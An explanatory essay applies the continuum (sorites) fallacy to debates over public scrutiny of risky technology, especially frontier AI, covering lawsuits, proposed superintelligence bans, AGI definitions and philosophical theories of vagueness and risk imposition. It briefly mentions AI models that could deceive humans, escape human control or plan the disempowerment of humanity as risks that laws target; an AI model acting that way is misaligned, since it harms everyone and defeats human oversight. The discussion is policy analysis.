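# The Continuum Fallacy and Public Scrutiny of Risky Technology Decisions

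## The dispute over which technology decisions the public should examine

Public scrutiny of a technology decision is examination of that decision by people outside the organisation that makes it, such as regulators, courts, independent testers and voters. Most technology decisions receive none, and hardly anyone minds when, for example, a software company changes the colours of its app without asking the public. A few decisions could kill large numbers of people who had no part in them. Other decisions fall between these extremes on a continuum, where each case differs only slightly from the next. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify a line on this continuum above which outsiders get to examine a decision, and where that line would go. Nuclear power, medicines and genetic engineering all provoked versions of this dispute. In the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) became the main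 subject, because a handful of companies are building systems that some of their own leaders describe as a possible threat to humanity.

### The demand and the reply

People who want more scrutiny argue first that a few people make decisions that affect a very large number. Tristan Harris, who campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, said on a podcast that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people". His remark is central to *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, an early 2026 Daily Maverick column by Steven Boykey Sidley. Harris added that the heads of the top AI laboratories put the chance of utopia at 80% and the chance of human extinction at 20%, and accept those odds. He named none of them in the quoted passage, so the figures are best read as his impression of their views.

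In a speech in Geneva in July 2026, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". He said that a few companies and a few countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that most nations have had no say. He also said that regulators keep a medicine from children until its maker has proved it safe, and that toys are tested, but AI reached children before anyone asked what it would do to them.

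The first complaint is that strangers bear a chance of harm. The second is that they cannot hold those responsible accountable, and this complaint would stand even if the harm turned out to be unlikely.

The usual reply is that every invention affects strangers. The printing press put scribes out of work and spread religious propaganda, and the car killed pedestrians, but the public did not vote on either. If affecting outsiders were enough to give them a claim, they would also have one over a new tractor or a new kind of shop. People who make this reply ask where the demand would stop, and they treat the lack of a precise answer as a reason to drop the demand.

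The blogger Andy Masley makes a more careful version of the argument in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that anyone builds. The Muslims buy land for a mosque, but the majority votes it down because it regards the mosque as part of a false religion. Masley argues that voting on every building or product lets a majority impose its way of life on everyone else. He thinks it obvious that a product should be allowed to exist even if only a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest are indifferent. He considers AI chatbots, which about a quarter of Americans say they use daily, to be like this product in many but not all respects.

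### A ladder of eight decisions

The later cases in this section involve AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by hand. During training, computers adjust billions of internal numbers to fit a mass of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws on AI use a figure of 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred million billion billion operations. Developers can estimate the compute before training begins, but they learn what the finished model can do only by testing it.

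A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it loses that status within a few years as more capable models are built. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, without public release, for example to write the company's software or to help design the next model. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists.

| | Decision | Who bears the risk, and of what |
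|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company changes the colours of its weather app | Users: mild annoyance |
| 2 | A start-up sells an AI fitness coach, which sets strenuous exercise plans, to adults who have read its warnings | Customers who accepted the risk: injury |
| 3 | A toy maker puts a chatbot into a doll for young children | Customers too young to judge the risk: distress, bad advice |
| 4 | A carmaker puts driverless cars on city streets | Passengers and passers-by: injury and death |
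| 5 | A social network changes the formula that ranks posts for a billion users | Users and non-users: slow, diffuse effects on public debate and elections |
| 6 | An AI company releases a new frontier model to the public | Anyone whom a user might harm with its help, for example by a cyberattack |
| 7 | An AI company sets an unreleased frontier model to work designing its successor | Possibly everyone, by a route that few outsiders can see |
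| 8 | An AI company trains a model that its own makers think could cause a catastrophe | Everyone: mass death, or loss of human control over AI |

The order roughly follows how many people could suffer and how badly, but parts of it are debatable. For example, a driverless car, unlike a ranking formula, can kill a pedestrian directly. Someone might also put internal deployment below public release, since fewer people can use the model. Such swaps make little difference to the dispute as long as the ends are far apart and intermediate cases can be added. Between the fitness coach for adults and the doll, one could add a fitness coach for seventeen-year-olds, then one for sixteen-year-olds, and so on down. Between an ordinary frontier model and a catastrophic one, one could add a long series of models, each trained with one percent more compute than the last.

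If Anyone Builds It's *Are you anti-technology?* sets out a shorter ladder of risks: gambling with your own life, with your customers' lives, with bystanders' lives and with the entire species. The page is on the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Each step on their ladder changes who bears the risk as well as how large it is, so the steps have clear boundaries that a purely numerical scale would lack.

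### Two opposite conclusions from one spectrum

Suppose someone starts at the low-risk end, with a company that owes the public no explanation of its app's colours. If the gaps between cases are filled in, the next case differs only slightly, and so small a difference seems unable to create a duty to explain. The same applies to each case after that. After enough steps, the arguer concludes that even the makers of a model that could cause a catastrophe owe outsiders no explanation. On this reasoning, the public should leave all such decisions alone.

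Now suppose someone starts with the riskiest decisions. If a company is about to train a model that its own staff think might kill a great many people, outsiders surely have a claim to examine that decision. It is hard to deny them the same claim when the model is very slightly less likely to do so, or when the next one is slightly less likely still. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that a weather app needs a public inquiry.

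Both arguers assume that a very small difference never matters, so their conclusions depend on which end of the continuum they start from. Those conclusions contradict each other, and most people would reject both. Philosophers call this pattern the continuum fallacy.

Few people explicitly argue that the public should examine every technology decision, or none. More often, one side attributes an extreme to the other. For example, when someone demands oversight of frontier models, a defender of the AI companies may ask whether the public must now approve every invention. More careful writers accept that some decisions need public scrutiny and others don't, but they draw the line in very different places.

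Yudkowsky and Soares set their threshold for public scrutiny near the top of the range of risk. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that they champion nuclear energy and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test treatments or vaccines. They think a risk that falls only on informed, willing customers is the customers' own business, so the fitness coach would not need public scrutiny. They even approve of London's coal burning during industrialisation, although it caused lung cancer among bystanders, because it raised living standards so much. They object to gambling with the whole human species in a very immature field and at what they regard as awful odds.

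Masley dislikes majority votes on private products, but he thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. He says the same about AI that would put extremely powerful weapons within easy reach, and he accepts that the public may respond to a dangerous concentration of wealth and power in the AI companies. His position could therefore cover the release of a frontier model, depending on what the model can do. Sidley's criterion in Daily Maverick is broader. He holds that the public has a legitimate claim over any system that shapes billions of lives, a test the social network's ranking formula would meet today. Guterres sets a lower threshold for children. He asked companies to pledge to deploy AI systems that children can reach only with child-specific safety tests and independent oversight, which would cover the doll.

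### Forms of public scrutiny

Some of this disagreement is only over what "scrutiny" means, since the word covers anything from publishing a test result to holding a referendum. These forms of scrutiny give outsiders different amounts of power over the decision.

Disclosure gives the public the least influence. The company publishes what it is building, how it tested the product and what went wrong, but still decides for itself what to do next. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for something similar in November 2026, saying that openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another. Disclosure takes little effort, and its value depends on how candid the company is.

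In a consultation, the company asks outsiders for their views but is free to ignore them. The legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) describe several attempts in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. The AI company Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta tried citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a question and make recommendations. These consultations are weakened because the company usually sets the agenda. Interviews with people who build AI suggest that firms consult the public quickly and on narrow points, and seldom on what to build.

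Even a modest arrangement for outside oversight can be hard to sustain. In an interview that Masley reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes Google's attempt at an outside ethics board. Its nine independent members had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. The board took two years to prepare and collapsed within a week of its announcement, after a campaign against one member, the head of a conservative think tank, led three others to step down. The episode supports Masley's worry in an unexpected way, because wider participation means giving influence to people whose views the existing participants may find offensive.

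An outside audit goes further than either, because independent experts test the product or inspect the company's records themselves and can find what the company left out of its own account. But an auditor with no further powers can only report the fault.

Outsiders can also take a decision to a court or an ombudsman, who may compel the company to answer. Cohen and Suzor think such challenges deserve more attention than they get. Polls measure what the majority wants, and the majority may never notice a threat that falls mainly on a small group. A lawsuit lets that group press its own case. In September 2026, for example, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November.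 After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

Under licensing, the company must produce the evidence and may not proceed until a public authority agrees. Most countries treat new medicines this way. Licensing adds delay and expense to harmless products as well as dangerous ones, which is a good reason not to require it for low-risk products such as weather apps. A public vote takes the decision away from the company altogether. Sidley wants one on transformative technologies, though he concedes in Daily Maverick that he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

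This ranking is approximate, since a court order can stop a project and a lax licensing office may never refuse anyone. But it separates questions that the two sides tend to treat as one. Cohen and Suzor say that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree. The talking doll may warrant an independent safety test with published results, but a referendum on it would be absurd. Masley's mosque example is an objection to votes, and a town that should not vote on a mosque may still inspect its wiring. Sidley moves from the claim that the public should have some say in how powerful systems are governed to the claim that it should vote on them, and the second claim needs its own argument.

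### The question in late 2026

Governments and courts are now under time pressure to settle which technology decisions the public should examine. In June 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In September Guterres called for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems may need stronger safeguards, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports, which raises the problem of where to draw the line. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight. Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), reprinted from Al Jazeera, described international regulation as distant while the United States and China compete, and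 noted that American technology executives had so far agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. On 12 November, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) lists them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law on unfair business practices, and argue, as quoted by Claims Journal, that no industry has the right to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". If they won, a judge would in effect set a limit on the most advanced models before Congress had set one. Other plaintiffs want the reverse. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers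 a September antitrust suit that accuses four of the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

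## What the continuum fallacy is, and when an appeal to a spectrum is fair

The argument that leads by small steps from a weather app to a catastrophic AI model is a modern case of a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. By this reasoning, two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, nor do a million. Every step looks sound, but the conclusion is plainly false. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap.

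The puzzle arises with vague words, which have borderline cases. A man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald" if the word neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives three conditions for building the puzzle. The cases must be ordered by whatever decides whether the word applies, such as the number of hairs on a head. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly. The word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other.

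### Three ways to write the argument

The conditional form spells out every step:

- One grain does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
- The premises continue in this way up to a million grains.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of logic, that "A" and "if A, then B" together yield "B". Few people want to reject this rule, which the argument applies 999,999 times.

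The inductive form replaces the long list with one general premise. Write F(n) for "n grains do not make a heap". Then:

- F(1).
- For every n, if F(n), then F(n + 1).
- Therefore F(n) for every n.

Mathematicians use the same method, mathematical induction, to prove that a formula holds for every whole number.

The line-drawing form takes both ends for granted and reasons towards the middle:

- F(1).
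- F(n) does not hold for every n.
- Therefore, for some n, F(n) holds and F(n + 1) does not.

Some numbers of grains make a heap, so there must be a smallest such number, and one grain fewer does not make a heap. But the general premise of the inductive form is that a single grain never makes that difference. Anyone who uses the word "heap" therefore seems to have to both draw an exact line and refuse to draw one. In policy debates, the line-drawing form is usually a demand that anyone who thinks some decisions need public scrutiny say exactly where the need begins.

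### Running the argument on public scrutiny

The eight decisions on the ladder differ in several ways at once, including who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it, so they do not form a clean sorites series. But suppose we rank decisions only by the chance that they kill a large number of outsiders. Say the chance is one in a trillion for the app's colours and one in ten for the model whose makers fear a catastrophe. If each decision in between is one percent riskier than the last, so that 1% is followed by 1.01%, only about 2,550 steps separate the two ends.

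Both the upward and the downward argument can be applied to this series. The upward argument relies on the premise that if a decision needs no scrutiny, neither does the next, slightly riskier one. The downward argument relies on the premise that if a decision needs scrutiny, so does the next, slightly safer one.

The two "if" premises are logically equivalent. Both rule out only a pair of neighbours in which the riskier decision needs scrutiny and the safer one does not. Anyone who believes that the app's colours need no scrutiny and that the catastrophic model does must therefore reject the premise. Keeping it means giving up one of those beliefs, and the argument gives no reason for choosing which. A committed libertarian may be happy to deny outsiders any claim over the catastrophic model, but would have to defend that denial directly, because the same chain of small steps equally supports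 scrutinising the weather app's colours.

The premise that fails is the tolerance premise, the claim that a very small difference can never change whether a word or a rule applies. We can see that it fails from how much it implies, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* credits to the logician George Boolos and illustrates with childhood. If being one day older never stops anyone being a child, and a one-day-old is a child, then so is someone aged 36,500 days, or about a hundred years. We can reject that absurd conclusion without knowing on which day childhood ends. Likewise, the tolerance premise implies that if the app's colours need no scrutiny, neither does a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of mass death. We can reject this too without knowing which of the 2,550 steps is faulty.

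According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Diana Raffman thinks the premise seems plausible because people confuse it with the weaker but true claim that we should classify two neighbouring cases alike when we consider them together. A regulator comparing two almost identical models, for example, would naturally treat them the same way. But the paradox needs a claim about cases considered one at a time, which doesn't follow from the weaker claim.

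### What theories of vagueness say about the small steps

If we reject the tolerance premise, that a small step never matters, standard logic implies that some small step does matter, so there is an exact point where heaps begin. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to this awkward consequence.

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so the tolerance premise is false. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, explains our ignorance by arguing that someone who knows a thing cannot be right about it by luck. On his account, speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary elsewhere, so a correct guess about a borderline case is only lucky. *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* (Collins, 2018) takes up the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's objection that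 usage could fix an exact boundary only if there were an exact set of speakers whose usage counted. It is unclear whether that set includes children who are still learning English, or foreigners who know a little of it.

Supervaluationists hold that speakers have never fully settled what a vague word means. Many exact definitions, which they call sharpenings, fit our usage equally well. For adult men, as Collins suggests, "short" could mean under 5'4", under 5'6" or under 5'8". A statement is true if true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. A man of 4'6" is therefore short, a man of 6'6" is not, and calling a man of 5'5" short is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise is false because every sharpening has a cut-off. But "there is an exact height at which men stop being short" is then true, although no statement that names the height is true.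 Williams, in the survey chapter *Vagueness*, calls this "perhaps disturbing".

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose that "this decision needs no public scrutiny" has the value 1 for the app's colours and falls evenly to 0 for the catastrophic model. Each step then loses about 1/2,550. On one standard method, Jan Łukasiewicz's, each "if" premise has a truth value of about 0.9996. On this view the tolerance premise is very nearly true, which explains its appeal, but over 2,550 steps the small losses add up to 1, leaving the conclusion completely false. Williams asks whether anyone could really be bald to degree 0.5456 exactly, and the theory seems to need a great many such mysterious numbers in place of one mysterious boundary.

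None of these theories supports the inference that the two ends are alike. For epistemicists, the app and the catastrophic model lie on opposite sides of a real boundary. For supervaluationists, the model needs scrutiny on every acceptable sharpening and the app on none. For degree theorists, "needs scrutiny" is completely true of the model and completely false of the app. The theories disagree about the middle of the series and about logic. Williams sees little sign that philosophers will settle on one of them, but a policy argument about the ends doesn't require them to.

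Peter Unger, whom Collins cites, took the more drastic view that vague concepts are incoherent and that there are no heaps at all, though he regarded this as a last resort. This view would hardly help someone who wants technology companies left alone. "Private", "harmless" and "free" are vague too, so the argument for leaving companies alone would fail along with the argument for examining them.

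### Three conclusions that people run together

The continuum fallacy is concluding that because there is no sharp boundary between two ends of a spectrum, there is no real difference between them, or no line can be justified. People switch between three conclusions, and it helps to answer them separately.

Day and night differ, even though nobody can say when one becomes the other. So it is a mistake to conclude, as some do, that there is no distinction between two things just because no sharp line separates them.

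The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't show that there are no clear cases. People who think it does may grant that risky and safe decisions differ in principle, but they insist that every actual decision lies in the grey area. Yet we recognise borderline cases by contrast with clear ones, and a series can have a wide blurred middle with clear cases at both ends. Whether a given AI model is a clear case depends on the facts about that model.

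The conclusion that no line can be justified is about rules, and it needs a different answer. Someone could agree that the ends differ and that there are clear cases, and still think any exact threshold is unfair to those who fall just above it. But a rule-maker chooses a threshold without claiming to have discovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. People can adopt that cut-off for a special purpose, though, and we then judge it by criteria such as its simplicity, its usefulness and how well it respects the clear cases. A threshold of eighteen does well by these criteria and a threshold of three does badly, although the word "child" has no sharp boundary. The sorites paradox does not settle whether a threshold is still arbitrary in some objectionable sense.

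### Near relatives of the fallacy

Rationalists, an online community interested in errors of reasoning, know a version of this mistake from Yudkowsky's *The Fallacy of Gray* (2008). Yudkowsky considers people who notice that nothing is purely black or white and conclude that everything is the same shade of gray. He grants that everyone is imperfect, but Gandhi and Stalin were not equally imperfect. The equivalent in debates about technology is "everything carries some risk", used to imply that a talking doll is as risky as an engineered virus. A wiki article, *Continuum fallacy*, treats "continuum fallacy" and "fallacy of gray" as synonyms. The two reach the same conclusion by different arguments. The sorites relies on a chain of small steps, and the reply is to reject the tolerance premise. The fallacy of gray relies only on the observation that there are no pure cases, so the reply is to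 compare the cases by degree.

Loki's wager takes its name from a Norse story in which the god Loki bet his head with a dwarf and lost. He admitted that the dwarf could have the head but denied him any part of the neck, and since nobody could agree where the neck began, Loki kept both. People make the same move when they refuse to discuss something until somebody has defined it exactly. A company might decline to talk about oversight of frontier models until regulators can list every model that counts as one. Unlike the continuum fallacy, which is a bad inference made during a discussion, this move blocks the discussion itself.

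Someone who poses a false dilemma offers only the extremes of a spectrum and ignores the middle. This mistake often accompanies the continuum fallacy, because a person who has "shown" that no line is possible can then demand a choice between examining everything and examining nothing. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses two critics of AI restrictions of a false dilemma. The dispute was over an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Mowshowitz thinks there are more options than the two he says the critics left, which were to build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible or to create a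 global body with almost unchecked power to stop it.

A causal slippery slope is a prediction that taking one step will lead people to take others, through precedent or political pressure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes such a prediction in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 podcast debate. He expects that if the government licensed AI models to prevent catastrophes, industries that felt threatened by AI would push to add other conditions, such as a ban on models that put people out of work. His prediction doesn't depend on the tolerance premise. He can agree that a catastrophe and a lost job are very different and still expect a licensing office to end up dealing with both. Only evidence about how such institutions behave could show whether he is right.

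### A test for fair appeals to a spectrum

Pointing out that cases lie on a spectrum is often reasonable. Yudkowsky distinguishes a critic who says a thing is darker than it looks, and lists the dark spots, from one who objects only that it isn't white. The same distinction applies to criticism of dividing lines. A fair appeal to a spectrum identifies a specific fault in a specific line, and there are three to look for.

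The line may be in the wrong place. Suppose a law required safety tests for chatbots in toys, but only in toys for children under three. A doll for four-year-olds would be exempt, although four-year-olds are hardly better than younger children at judging what a chatbot tells them. Comparing these neighbouring cases gives a good reason to raise the age.

A spectrum may put cases in the wrong order. If a law applied only to AI products with more than a million users, it would miss an unreleased frontier model that a company is using to design its successor. Lowering the threshold to half a million wouldn't help, because that model may have only a few hundred users. The law needs a different measure, because the number of users is a poor guide to the danger.

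A case that someone calls clear may also be borderline. A campaigner might treat the social network's ranking formula as an obvious candidate for licensing, even though people who agree on all the facts still disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to one way of checking from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, for example, may settle it by calculating his body mass index. Better checks can also remove much of the doubt about AI models, since nobody can be sure whether a new model can help a user build a weapon until someone tests it. That doubt is a reason to test the model rather than leave it alone, and testing is already a form of scrutiny if outsiders do it.

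An objection fails the test if it would work equally well against any line, including lines the objector accepts. For example, the question "Where exactly does childhood end?" works as well against a minimum driving age as against a rule about dolls, but most people who ask it about dolls don't want eight-year-olds to drive.

### From fire to the printing press

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's statement. The commenter went through fire, the printing press, cars, television and mobile phones, found a moral panic over each, and concluded that the statement was an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

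This fails as an argument against having a line. The statement's conditions apply only to superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the printing press would never have had to meet them. The comparison works only if we must demand of every earlier invention whatever we demand of superintelligence. That assumption is the tolerance premise again, applied in much larger steps than usual.

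The comment does make a fair point about how the rule would work. If the public never fully accepts any new technology, a ban that lasts until there is strong public support might never end. Supporters of the statement could answer by saying how much support would be enough and who would measure it.

### Whether "superintelligence" is too vague to ban

In his debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, Ball called both superintelligence and the idea of banning it "quite nebulous". On its own, that would have been a poor objection, because the word has clear cases even for him. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that there was an 80% to 90% chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years.

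But Ball went on to imagine an AI system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. A law has to define what it bans, he argued, and a plausible definition of superintelligence would cover this system too. He was claiming that the line would be in the wrong place, and that claim passes the test. Its strength depends on whether the system would be safe. Tegmark might well say that the ability to speed up AI research is the dangerous part.

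Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. If credible experts thought a company's system could cause serious harm, the company would have to persuade independent experts that the risks were acceptably small, as drug makers do. Zvi reports that Tegmark had made a related point when the statement came out, saying that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

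The child labour example is a good answer to anyone who wants a definition before discussion can start, but a weaker one to Ball, who was asking what the eventual statute would say. Tegmark's licensing scheme has the same problem, because someone must still decide which systems could cause serious harm and so need a licence, and "could cause serious harm" has borderline cases too. His scheme moves the vagueness from a statutory definition to the judgement of experts, who can at least examine the particular system.

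Since September 2026 there has been a definition to examine. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose to ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the first part of the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The word "match" makes a large difference, because a system reaches human level before exceeding it. "A broad range" of tasks is also a much lower bar than "essentially all" in the Future of Life Institute's statement. The system Ball imagined would very probably fall under the ban.

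Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Reason's November column *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This too is a fair kind of objection, since it identifies existing systems that the definition would cover. It matters more because breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison, and people need to know in advance what is illegal. The sponsors could reply that some systems in use today ought to be illegal. If they don't believe that, they should tighten the definition, but the objection gives them no reason to abandon it.

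### Whether AGI is a threshold at all

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for policymakers. They say at the outset that the usual complaint, that AGI has no agreed definition, misses the point, so their argument is not that AGI is too vague to regulate.

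Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in particular happens when AI crosses the AGI threshold. When the Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb, it clearly worked, and the effect on the world was immediate. They don't expect either to be true of AGI. They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds. Some refer to effects on the world, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which nobody can check until AI has spread through the economy. Others refer to humanlike inner workings, which researchers cannot easily observe. The most common kind relies on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system useful.

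They also separate capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. A model that only answers questions has less power than the same model with control of a company's bank account. On their view, people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, so no level of capability marks the point where humanity loses control.

This is a fair appeal by the test above, because it is an objection to the ordering. If danger depends on access and supervision as well as capability, a line on a scale of capability alone will misplace some systems. But the objection does not fully support the essay's conclusion. Capability limits what a system can do with any given access, so it belongs in the ordering even if other things do too. A rule can also use a threshold to decide when checks begin, even if danger does not jump at that point, just as a drug is no more dangerous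 on the day its maker applies for approval than on the day before. Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulation to reinforce human oversight where necessary, and early warning systems for AI that improves itself. Those measures also need lines, so the essay is best read as an argument for drawing them somewhere other than at "AGI".

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner reached a similar view of the word in 2026 by a different argument. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from a distance but is diffuse up close. Serious people had dated its arrival to April 2025, December 2025 or February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so a system can meet one definition long before it meets another. In the terms used here, today's best systems are borderline cases of AGI, and it is a mistake to treat them as clearly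 AGI or clearly not. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still useful as a rough direction, because existing systems are still far enough from it.

Some of this trouble is ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, rather than vagueness. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* contrasts two definitions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defines AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, defines it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A speaker or a statute can remove the ambiguity by specifying which meaning is intended. The chosen meaning would still have borderline cases, as nearly every word in a statute does.

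*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. The post argues that such systems would be AGI, or very close to it. If so, the spectrum still has a far end even if AGI is rejected as a milestone, and people would still have to decide what checks to place on those systems.

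Toner suggests that people who expect a turning point should name the event they have in mind, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Either would give a legislature something more definite to work with than "AGI". There would still be borderline cases. If a company's staff review one in every thousand of the decisions its research agents make, it is unclear whether its research is fully automated, and legislators who used the phrase in a law would have to specify whether such a case counts.

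## How large a risk must be before others have a claim to object

Whether fully automated AI research is dangerous enough for outsiders to have a say depends on how likely it is to harm them, and how badly. A legislature could define such research precisely without knowing either. For about fifty years, philosophers have argued over a simpler version of this question, asking how small a chance of harm must be before the people exposed to it have no grounds for complaint.

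### Nozick's question

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) starts from the view that people have natural rights, which others may not normally override without consent. Breaking someone's arm violates such a right. It is less clear whether an act violates it when the chance of breaking the arm is one in a thousand, or one in a billion.

Nozick considers a cutoff probability that falls as the harm gets worse, since a single cutoff for all harms would treat a risk of a bruise like an equal risk of death. One way to set such a cutoff is by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act would violate someone's rights once its expected harm to that person reached some fixed value.

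The obvious threshold for expected harm is the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If, for illustration, we count a death as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of one cent, so imposing it would also violate a person's rights. The same would be true of any smaller chance of death, because the tradition counts every theft as a violation, however small.

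Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for this tradition to draw the line. In a footnote, he suggests that the problem may be how the question is framed. If we start with probabilities that vary continuously and ask for a cutoff, almost any answer between 0 and 1 will look arbitrary. A better theory might pick out a point for reasons unrelated to probability, or it might order acts differently and permit some with a higher expected harm than others it forbids. He knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind.

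### The paralysis problem

The simplest answer to Nozick is that no chance of harm is too small to count. Philosophers object that this would forbid almost everything:

- Everyone has a right that others not injure or kill them.
- Everyone therefore has a right that others not expose them to any risk of injury or death.
- Almost everything people do exposes someone else to some such risk.
- Nobody may infringe a right without its holder's consent.
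- Nobody can get the consent of everyone whom their daily activities put at risk.
- Therefore almost everything people do is wrong.

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) gives an example that shows why the second premise is attractive. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, and the chamber turns out to be empty. The neighbour is neither hurt nor frightened, but we would still think the man had violated the neighbour's rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, a court could punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would excuse what he did.

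The third premise is hard to deny. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, and someone who makes toast could start a fire that kills the people next door. Smith puts the risk from toast at roughly one in billions.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. This argument reaches the same extreme as the one that ended with a public inquiry into a weather app, but it applies one rule to risks of every size instead of using a chain of small steps. It is a problem for anyone who objects to AI companies simply because they impose a risk on strangers without asking, since that objection relies on the second premise, which counts equally against making toast.

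Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two possible solutions to the paralysis problem. One is to limit the right against risk to risks above a threshold. The other is to let people sometimes infringe rights but require them to compensate those whose rights they infringe. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

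### Russian roulette below the threshold

If the right covers only risks above one in 500,000, making toast is permissible and ordinary Russian roulette is not. But Smith imagines a man who puts one bullet into one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of death is one in 600,000, so the neighbour has no complaint under this threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since the man can add revolvers until his game is less likely to kill than a toaster. A bystander may still use force to stop him, but not to stop a neighbour making toast, so no cutoff based on probability alone can separate the two acts.

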